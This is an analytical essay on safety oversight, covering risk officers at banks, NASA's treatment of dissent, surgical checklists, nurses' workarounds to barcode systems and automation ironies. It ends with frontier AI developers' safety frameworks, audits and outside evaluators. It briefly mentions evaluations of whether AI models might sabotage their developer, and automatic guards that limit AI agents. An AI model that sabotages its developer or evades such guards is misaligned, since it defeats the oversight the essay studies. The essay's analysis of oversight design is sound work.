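Ellul and Yerramilli used annual reports and other public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was from 1994 to 2009. The index covered whether a designated officer managed risk across the whole company, how important that officer was in the company, and how well the board oversaw risk.

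Their main measure of danger was *tail risk*, which they calculated from a company's share price:

tail risk = −(average return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year)

In a year with 250 trading days, this covers about the worst 12 days. If the shares fell by an average of 6% on those days, the company's tail risk was 6%.

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets, and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study by Keys and colleagues, which found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders that paid their risk managers a larger share of top executives' pay.

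A bank with cautious directors may avoid dangerous loans and also give its risk officer a high rank. The officer will then seem to have prevented losses that the bank would have avoided anyway. There were signs of this in the data. Companies with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next 11 years and did not strengthen it more than other companies did, which suggests that they had a lasting taste for risk.

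The bias could instead make strong risk officers look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to appoint one.

To reduce these problems, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in different years. This removes the effect of anything permanent, such as a culture that is always cautious, but not the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that their effect is very hard to separate from that of risk management. Their study is reasonable evidence that strong risk management reduces losses, and weaker evidence about how much.

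The effect of the post is also hard to separate from the effect of the person in it. A high rank gives a risk officer more power, but it probably attracts better candidates too. To tell which matters more, researchers would need to study cases where the officer changed but the post's powers stayed the same.

Another result suggests that such posts are in most danger in quiet years. Shares in companies with higher scores did better during the crisis, but in other years the score made no visible difference to returns. A bank that weakened its risk officer in a quiet year would therefore probably not see its share price fall as a warning.

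### Would anyone use the power?

Critics of formal posts can object that the power to stop work does little good if using it ends a career. In June 2006, Charlie Camarda lost his job as director of engineering at the Johnson Space Center days before a shuttle launch. *NASA engineer quits 5 days before launch* (2006) cites unnamed sources who said he had been feuding with NASA's administrator and the shuttle programme's manager over the treatment of engineers who had raised concerns about the flight.

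*NASA JSC's Head of Engineering Re-Assigned Days Before STS-121 Launch* (2006) reports that NASA moved the Johnson Space Center's head of engineering to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, and that his deputy took over immediately. NASA (2004) describes the Engineering and Safety Center as a provider of independent tests and reviews. Anonymous accounts don't establish why NASA moved him, but engineers who read them might well have concluded that dissent was risky, just as NASA was giving engineering departments like his more of the technical authority.

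A simple model shows how much such fears could matter. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that a release is dangerous. Let *h* be what it would cost her personally, in guilt as well as blame, to have let a dangerous release through, and let *c* be the cost she expects to suffer if she stops it. She will use her power when:

*p* × *h* > *c*

Suppose she counts losing her job as a harm of 10 units and thinks a stop would give her a 50% chance of losing it, so *c* is 5. If she counts a disaster as a harm of 100 units, she will stop any release with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. A less conscientious officer, who counts a disaster as a harm of only 20, will stop only those with more than a 25% chance. The first officer would therefore stop a release with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the second would let it through.

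If the organisation protects the post so well that a stop carries only a 5% chance of dismissal, *c* falls to 0.5. The thresholds become 0.5% and 2.5%, and both officers stop the release. Neither officer has become braver, but the outcome no longer depends on which of them holds the post. However, an officer who loses almost nothing by stopping work may stop far too much of it, so the organisation needs someone who can overrule her, preferably someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

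Defenders of formal posts propose protected tenure, automatic escalation and recorded overrides so that the officer needs less courage. As an example of long tenure, the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A long fixed term makes it harder to punish an officer for an unwelcome decision. But it protects a timid or careless officer just as well, and it may not help someone who hopes to work for the same managers afterwards.

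With automatic escalation, an unresolved disagreement goes to a higher level whether or not anyone asks, so the officer doesn't have to go over her manager's head. The worried emails about Columbia went no higher partly because somebody had to choose to pass them on. NASA's present process is only partly automatic. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, the person who disagrees must specifically ask for a record and a decision from higher management. Escalation also works badly if the executive at the top most wants to launch.

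A manager who has to sign a statement that he overruled the officer takes on some of the risk, because everyone can see who made the decision if the release then causes harm. But an organisation can get used to signing such statements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of these waivers had gone ten years without a review. An override that expired unless a manager signed it again would be harder to forget.

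None of the three cases measures whether officers with these protections stop dangerous work more often than officers without them, so the reply is plausible but unproven. Its weakest point may be that all three protections help only after the officer has noticed something wrong and decided to object. With a default stop, she only has to withhold a signature, and the team has to persuade her that the work is safe. Columbia's engineers were in the opposite position, because the mission would continue unless they could prove it was dangerous.

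## Can checklists, fixed triggers and technical locks replace a good overseer?

A default stop reduces the courage an officer needs, and other measures reduce the attention, memory or skill a job needs. Safety engineers have a standard ranking of such measures, with those that rely most on people near the bottom.

### The ranking of safety measures

The best-known version is the *hierarchy of controls* used by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The table gives its five levels, with invented examples from a workshop and from the release of an AI model.

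| Level | In a workshop | In an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Stop using a toxic solvent | Leave out a dangerous feature |
| Substitution: replace it with something safer | Use a milder solvent | Release a less capable model |
| Engineering controls: add a barrier or a forced step | Fit a saw that won't start with its guard open | Use release software that won't publish an unsigned model |
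| Administrative controls: procedures and training | Teach staff the safety rules | Give reviewers a checklist and a course |
| Protective equipment | Hand out gloves | No close equivalent |

According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, the top three levels control a hazard "without significant human interaction". Removing a solvent from the building protects even a tired worker, whereas gloves protect him only if he remembers to wear them every day. Chapanis's rubber wheel also helped every pilot, including the careless ones, on every landing. *From safety science to operational reality* describes a US Veterans Health Administration ranking that explicitly accounts for how much a measure depends on people continuing to comply. Measures near the top should therefore do well on the change-of-occupant test.

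The ranking is well supported for accidents at work. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, assessed 100 studies, 16 of them randomised trials. It found strong evidence that engineering controls, alone or with other measures, worked better than other approaches. Measures aimed at individuals had smaller effects, and the evidence that they worked was generally limited.

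It is less clear that the ranking holds elsewhere. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) examine its use in English hospitals in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, and write only of the "supposed effectiveness" of its levels. A saw's guard protects against a known hazard in a known place, whereas a reviewer of AI models often has to identify the hazard first. The ranking also compares types of measure, so a badly designed lock may be worse than a well-run procedure.

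### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is an administrative control, near the bottom of the ranking. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team checks who the patient is, where to operate, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether the sponge and needle count is complete. Two large studies of the checklist's introduction had very different results.

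Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from almost every hospital that performed surgery in the province. They compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

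| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of the complication figures | Trained staff who followed each patient | Administrative records |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so a halving like the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely. But if the observed fall was real and due to the checklist, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, a large benefit from a short conversation.

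One explanation is that hospitals in rich countries had less to gain. Four of the eight hospitals were in high-income countries, and deaths there fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was also not statistically significant. Each hospital's percentages can be used to estimate the total for the four, which is about 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after it. With so few deaths, the two studies don't clearly conflict on deaths in rich countries. They do conflict on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals and hardly changed in Ontario.

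Ontario's patients also had lower-risk operations. About 61% were outpatients, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, and a fifth of Ontario's operations were on eyes. But this can't explain everything, because Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency patients either. Their administrative records may have missed some complications, but were less likely to miss deaths.

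The way hospitals introduced the checklist may have mattered more. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told the leaders where their hospitals were weak, held a teleconference, sent a training video and visited every site. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, but it did not require formal team training beforehand.

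This explanation also has a problem, since 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran some special programme or course when they introduced the checklist. The hospitals may have run it less well, but Urbach and colleagues had no measure of programme quality. They did find that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, had no better results than the others.

Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the discussion the checklist calls for. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients whose checklist was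 complete, and did not fall among the others. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of completing the checklist, because a checklist can hardly have so large an effect and staff probably skipped items more often when a patient was already in danger.

The eight hospitals may also have improved because their staff knew that researchers were studying them. The results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but staff were taking part in the study either way. At one hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues measured. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Since teams did not use the six steps more often, the fall must have another explanation, perhaps better briefings, extra care during the study or luck.

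At another hospital the checklist seems to have worked as intended. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist exposed a step that prevents infections and that staff often left out. An AI company could expect the most from a checklist in similar circumstances, such as when reviewers regularly forget to ask for a test that is known to find faults. When staff leave, the company would keep the form but could lose the kind of leadership and training that made the checklist work in the eight hospitals.

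### How nurses got round the barcode

Barcode checking of medicines is an engineering control. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the packet, and software warns if they don't match the prescription. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon and colleagues, 2010) compared units of an academic hospital before and after they adopted such a system. Errors in giving medicines, apart from errors of timing, fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%. The study was not randomised, but this is a large reduction.

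The same system also eliminated copying errors. Before it arrived, staff made mistakes in 6.1% of the prescriptions they copied into the patient's medication record. The new software transferred prescriptions electronically, so nobody had to copy them. The results fit the ranking well because eliminating a task removed all of its errors, while a scan that a nurse still had to perform removed about two-fifths.

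Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used medication barcode scanners at five American hospitals. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of computer records from four of the hospitals, and identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that they had stuck to doorframes or carts, or wore several copies on a sleeve. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each one, although another packet might contain a different dose. When the software required a second nurse to confirm a risky medicine, that nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking at it.

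Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 recorded doses. That figure leaves out some of the most dangerous workarounds, such as scanning a copied wristband, which requires no override. The record then shows a correct scan, even though the patient may be in another room. A manager who relied on the records could therefore think the system was safer than it was.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 types of cause for the barcode workarounds, including chewed wristbands, torn labels, dead batteries, poor wireless connections and emergencies. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see the warning on the screen. Careless nurses were not the main problem, and a more conscientious nurse would still have had a cart that was too big. These problems have persisted. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that the safety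 organisation ECRI included barcode workarounds among its ten main concerns for patients that year.

A hospital couldn't simply abolish the override, since a patient may urgently need a medicine whose label won't scan. Even with a lock in place, the hospital needs competent people to judge when an exception is justified and to notice when exceptions have become routine.

### Locking the release review

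In a release review, a *fixed trigger* is a written condition that requires someone to review a model, such as the model reaching a capability threshold in the company's policy. A default stop then blocks the release until the reviewer signs. With both in place, no one has to be worried enough to ask for a review, and no one has to interrupt a release already under way. But neither the trigger nor the stop checks the quality of the test report.

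The three invented reviewers show how much such a lock can do. Let *r* be the share of faulty models that someone reviews and *m* the reviewer's miss probability. Then:

share of faulty models released = 1 − *r* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose that without a lock, staff send 80% of faulty models for review. The last column assumes that managers override the lock for 10% of both faulty and sound models, about as often as the nurses overrode the barcode system.

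| Reviewer | Released with no lock | Released with a lock | Released with a lock and overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (*m* = 0.05) | 24% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Average (*m* = 0.10) | 28% | 10% | 19% |
| Weak (*m* = 0.30) | 44% | 30% | 37% |

The lock helps no matter who holds the post. Even with overrides, a company with an average reviewer would release about a third fewer faulty models than without the lock. The lock also protects the company when the post is vacant, by blocking all releases. In the earlier example of six-month vacancies, this would cut the share of faulty reports that get through from 23% to 10%.

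However, the lock makes the choice of reviewer more important. Without a lock, the weak reviewer's company releases less than twice as many faulty models as the skilled reviewer's, because both companies release many models that nobody has reviewed. With a lock and no overrides, the weak reviewer's company releases six times as many. A company that installs a lock and then appoints a cheaper reviewer would lose much of the benefit.

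Staff can also get round a trigger without breaking any rule. If a company requires a review for every large update, a team in a hurry can split its update into several small ones. A reviewer with 20 approvals a day may sign them without looking, as the second nurse did when confirming medicines. In both cases, the records would show full compliance. A company could reduce these problems by making the proper route quick, counting overrides, and letting reviewers demand a review even when no trigger applies.

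### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a deeper difficulty, drawing on chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. She observes that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator with whatever they can't work out how to automate, so he ends up with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and little help with them.

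One of those tasks is to watch the automatic system. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Someone required to sign a test report can likewise sign it without taking in the results.

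Bainbridge sees a more serious irony in that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check it. He can't repeat its calculations fast enough, so he can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. He is also there to deal with events that the procedures don't cover. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence, a problem that the reactor crews with the stuck gauges also faced.

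She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act and so may lose the skills to do it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that unskilled people can't supervise automation, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't show that automation makes things worse overall. Suppose that 90 of every 100 faults in test reports are easy to find and ten are hard, and that a reviewer misses 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or about five in total. If software catches all the easy ones, only three faults get through, although the reviewer now misses 30% of the faults left to her, up from about 5%. But if she gets out of practice and starts to miss half of the hard faults, five will get through again and the company will have gained nothing. Bainbridge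 gives reasons to expect such a loss of skill but doesn't estimate its size.

With automation, organisations also rely somewhat less on the overseer and more on the designers. In aviation, engineers first decide what a system must do to be safe and then verify that it does it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace failures to the earlier work of identifying hazards and setting requirements. The designers of the 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this early work the hardest to do well and say it needs human skill and experience even when software automates some of the checks.

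Similarly, someone has to choose the triggers for a release review. If she forgets a type of danger, the triggers won't warn any later reviewer about it, so her omission is one of Reason's latent conditions. A mistake in the triggers affects every release until somebody corrects it, whereas a reviewer's mistake usually affects only one. But designers can work without a release deadline, ask many colleagues to criticise a draft, and try it on past cases. Relying on them is therefore often better than relying on one hurried reviewer, but the organisation still depends on people.

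### What a lock can take over

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't just stop in flight, so someone or something has to keep it stable. Holding back an unreleased AI model is closer to the simple case, because a delay usually costs money and little else. Switching off a system that a hospital depends on could harm patients, so a person may need to decide how to do it.

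Bainbridge argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For the same reason, an AI agent that can do damage faster than a person can read its actions would need automatic limits.

Such limits can be fairly simple. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *guards*, separate protection systems that keep a machine within a safe region. In a nuclear plant, guards can limit pressure and temperature without measuring the reactor core in detail. For an AI agent, a guard might block payments above a fixed sum without having to establish why the agent was trying to make them.

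| Part of oversight | What a lock can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a review | Require one when a listed condition applies | Choose the conditions and notice dangers that are missing from the list |
| Checking the evidence | Confirm that the required tests ran and the scores are within limits | Judge whether the tests measure the danger |
| Keeping two reviewers independent | Hide the first verdict | Read the report properly |
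| Approving a release | Prevent it until someone signs | Decide whether to sign |
| Stopping a running system | Cut it off at a measurable limit | Decide what to do when stopping would also cause harm |
| Making exceptions | Record each one and make it expire | Judge whether it is justified |

A lock can therefore replace an overseer's vigilance and persistence much more easily than her judgement. It could have spared Frances Kelsey from renewing her objections to thalidomide every 60 days, as the 1962 law later spared her successors. But she would still have had to think of asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, unless somebody had already put that question on a checklist. If only one person in a company thinks of such questions, the company may gain more by having her help write the triggers and choose the tests than by having her sign every report.

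## How do AI developers assign authority over safety?

However good a company's safeguards are, somebody has to decide what triggers them, approve model releases and rule on exceptions. AI developers assign these jobs in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies that made commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul have published one.

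### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides authority between its chief executive and a *responsible scaling officer*. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Internal specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for developing or deploying models can go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for implementing the policy, receives reports of violations, and uses their judgement to interpret the policy.

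The chief executive and the officer must both approve the report, so either can apparently stop a plan by refusing. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or how long the officer serves. The officer therefore has information and formal power, but no written protection if they refuse. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal may only delay the plan until a new officer takes over.

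The policy does not provide for a deputy or a vacancy. This could mean that nobody can approve a report while the post is empty, which would be a default stop, or that the chief executive decides alone. Suppose the chief executive would approve 50% of dangerous plans and the officer 10%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both had to approve, 5% of dangerous plans would go ahead. If the chief executive decided alone whenever the post was empty, and it was empty 14% of the time, as in the earlier example of a company that takes six months to find each new reviewer, about 11% would go ahead in the long run. One sentence naming a deputy would remove most of that difference, provided the deputy was competent.

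Anthropic's chief executive and the officer normally make the decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes an exception in which both bodies must approve a decision to go ahead if it relies on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create. In version 3.4, their approval is required only if this argument plays "a major role". The officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the board reviews the officer's own decision.

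Staff have some means of objecting. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, so many people would see a misleading argument. Employees can report violations anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These rules apply whoever holds the posts, but they depend on an employee being willing to complain.

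### Committees at OpenAI and vaguer arrangements elsewhere

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, gave committees a larger role in the framework that Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

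A group should cope better than a single officer when someone leaves, because the remaining members can carry on. However, leaders who can decide without the group can also ignore its advice when that advice is most inconvenient. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but a release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. Under the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. A busy board would therefore delay a release at Naver but not at OpenAI.

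Google DeepMind's framework was much less specific about who decides. It referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework, but did not specify whether they advise or oversee, and it gave no executive dedicated responsibility for risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that it relied heavily on discretionary wording, such as saying that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Outsiders can't tell from the framework who could overrule a release, or who would take over if that person left. Google DeepMind may well have clear internal rules, but only its employees could then notice if it broke them.

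Meta mentioned a leadership team that makes decisions, and it set clear criteria for those decisions. It promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could already do the same harm. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". This wording does not require xAI to shut the system down, and xAI was already free to do so.

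Some smaller or less prominent developers wrote more precise rules. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Because G42 defined the membership by post, anyone who takes over one of these posts joins the board automatically. At Amazon, a team that finds a model over a danger threshold must report it to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, so two people still get the warning if one of those posts is empty.

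### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within each area, the evaluators gave more weight to the criteria they judged more important. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

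| Governance criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | At least 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Named owners for risks | 50% | 25% or less | 25% or less | 25% or less | 25% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
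| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Governance as a whole | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Anthropic had the only dedicated risk officer, while OpenAI had a strong board committee and scored 90% for its advisory group. A company could adopt both arrangements. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework with the best governance provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This gap was wider than in the other three areas, so a lack of workable examples can't be the main reason for the companies' weak governance.

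The companies also scored poorly on culture, with eight of the twelve at 10% or less for risk-aware habits among staff. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because its framework includes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of danger. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for letting staff speak up. Anthropic's score reflected anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a promise not to use contracts to stop employees publicly criticising its safety.

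The scores measure what companies published, not what they did, so a company that ignored its written promises could still score well, and a careful company with a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. They also scored whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for an incompetent auditor. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

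The evaluation has another gap for the change-of-occupant test, because the governance topics that Stelling and colleagues list do not include deputies or vacancies. Anthropic would presumably have scored the same 75% for its officer if the post had been vacant at the time. The score applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

### The three lines

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the *three-lines model*. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, such as the engineers who train and release an AI model, and they must control that risk day to day. The second line is specialists such as risk officers, who set standards for the engineers, check their work and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who take no part in the work of the first two lines, examine whether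 both are doing their jobs effectively, and report to the board.

In the invented company, the test team and the release team are in the first line, and the reviewer who can refuse approval is in the second. An internal auditor might pick ten past releases and, without repeating the reviews, check whether the reviewer saw the raw results, how long each review took, and how often a manager overrode a refusal. She could discover that the reviewer had one afternoon to read each four-hundred-page report, a fact that neither the reviewer nor the manager may want to tell the board.

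Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer belonged to the model's first line or its second. Under version 3.4, the officer still approves decisions on development and deployment, which is first-line work, and oversees compliance with the policy, which is second-line work. The officer would therefore sometimes have to check their own decisions, like the Johnson Space Center official who reviewed his own safety advice. OpenAI's advisory group fits the second line better because it makes recommendations and leaves the decision to others.

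The third line, internal audit, was almost absent from the frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for it, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%, for applying its general corporate audit to its AI framework. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its own procedures. Reviewers could therefore confirm that the two required people had signed a report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

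### A proposal for internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes what a third line might look like at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan. The auditors could work at three levels.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | What they can miss |
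|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether danger tests and filters work as claimed | Fast, as models and attacks change | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | How dangerous the model is, and whether to release it |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override, how disputes reach the top | Slowest | Technical controls that fail in practice |

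Governance audits cost the least and disturb engineers the least, since they consist mostly of interviews and reading documents. They are also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had a risk register and written procedures in 2017 but left a known software weakness unrepaired until attackers used it. They conclude that a company needs audits at more than one level.

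Choosing who should do the audits is harder. Employees know the company's systems and can review secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may see their reports as the company assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. They cite Monzo, a British bank that began with fully outsourced audit in 2018, moved to a mixture, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI company that recruited auditors from its own safety teams would need a waiting period so that nobody audited a control they had recently designed.

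Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year, which may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If a safeguard breaks on a random day and the next audit always finds the fault, annual audits would leave it broken for six months on average, long enough for one or two major releases. Quarterly audits would cut the average to about six weeks, and most faults would be found before another release. But the same engineers would have to answer auditors' questions four times as often, so Gomez and colleagues suggest quarterly audits only for the areas of highest risk or after a serious incident. They also suggest automatic monitoring of technical controls and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

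How thorough an audit can be depends on the auditors' access. They need interviews and incident records to see how a company works in practice, because organisation charts and policies only show how it intends to work. To judge a model's dangers, they may also need test data, system logs or the model itself, and each additional person with access could leak this material. Gomez and colleagues propose secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions to reduce this risk. If a company still refuses access, they want the auditors to state openly that their assurance is limited.

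Gomez and colleagues analyse options in their proposal but don't test them. They leave open which mixture of employees and outsiders would work best, how to audit controls that exist only in AI, and how auditors should divide the work with safety teams and external evaluators. People who understand both auditing and advanced AI are also scarce. An audit function would still depend partly on who does the auditing, because a weak auditor with full access might accept a plausible explanation that a better one would question. Auditors also normally can't stop a release. They can tell the board that its approval process has broken down, but the board has to act on it.

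### Bringing in outside evaluators

Auditors employed by a company depend on it for their pay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host *embedded evaluators*, assessors from outside organisations who work within the company. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

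In November, Amodei (2026) followed his proposal with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary actions Anthropic had taken towards them. He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A voluntary pledge relies on their willingness. Anthropic and OpenAI could each end the arrangement, and a new chief executive might feel less bound by a predecessor's promise.

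Earlier reviews by outsiders show what evaluators based inside an AI company could add. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of whether its models might sabotage the company. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, another testing organisation, access to the internal reasoning of two models, but limited how long the access lasted and how much the testers could examine. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and ask about things nobody had thought to put in a report, and they would depend less on the company's choice of evidence.

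Independent overseers need the freedom to publish what they find as well as access. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has since gone further in its rules for outside reviewers of risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

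Even these reviewers can't block a decision. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but the policy doesn't require it to wait for their comments before acting. The review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. An embedded evaluator with the same powers would be well placed to see problems, and their warnings might influence the board, employees or the public, but the chief executive and the officer would still make the decision.

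Working inside the company could also weaken an evaluator's independence, a risk Boeing's certification staff faced too. An evaluator employed elsewhere is better protected than Boeing's staff were, unless that employer gets most of its income from AI companies. To address this risk, Anthropic's policy excludes outside review teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on AI companies.

### When leaders change the rule

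A written rule stays in place when its author leaves, but the people in charge can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's policy once committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment, a change that did not require a safeguard to fail or anyone to break a rule.

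The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The rewrite changed competitors' behaviour from an exception in the policy to a central part of it.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its main reason is that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that a fixed list of controls for future models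 was too rigid.

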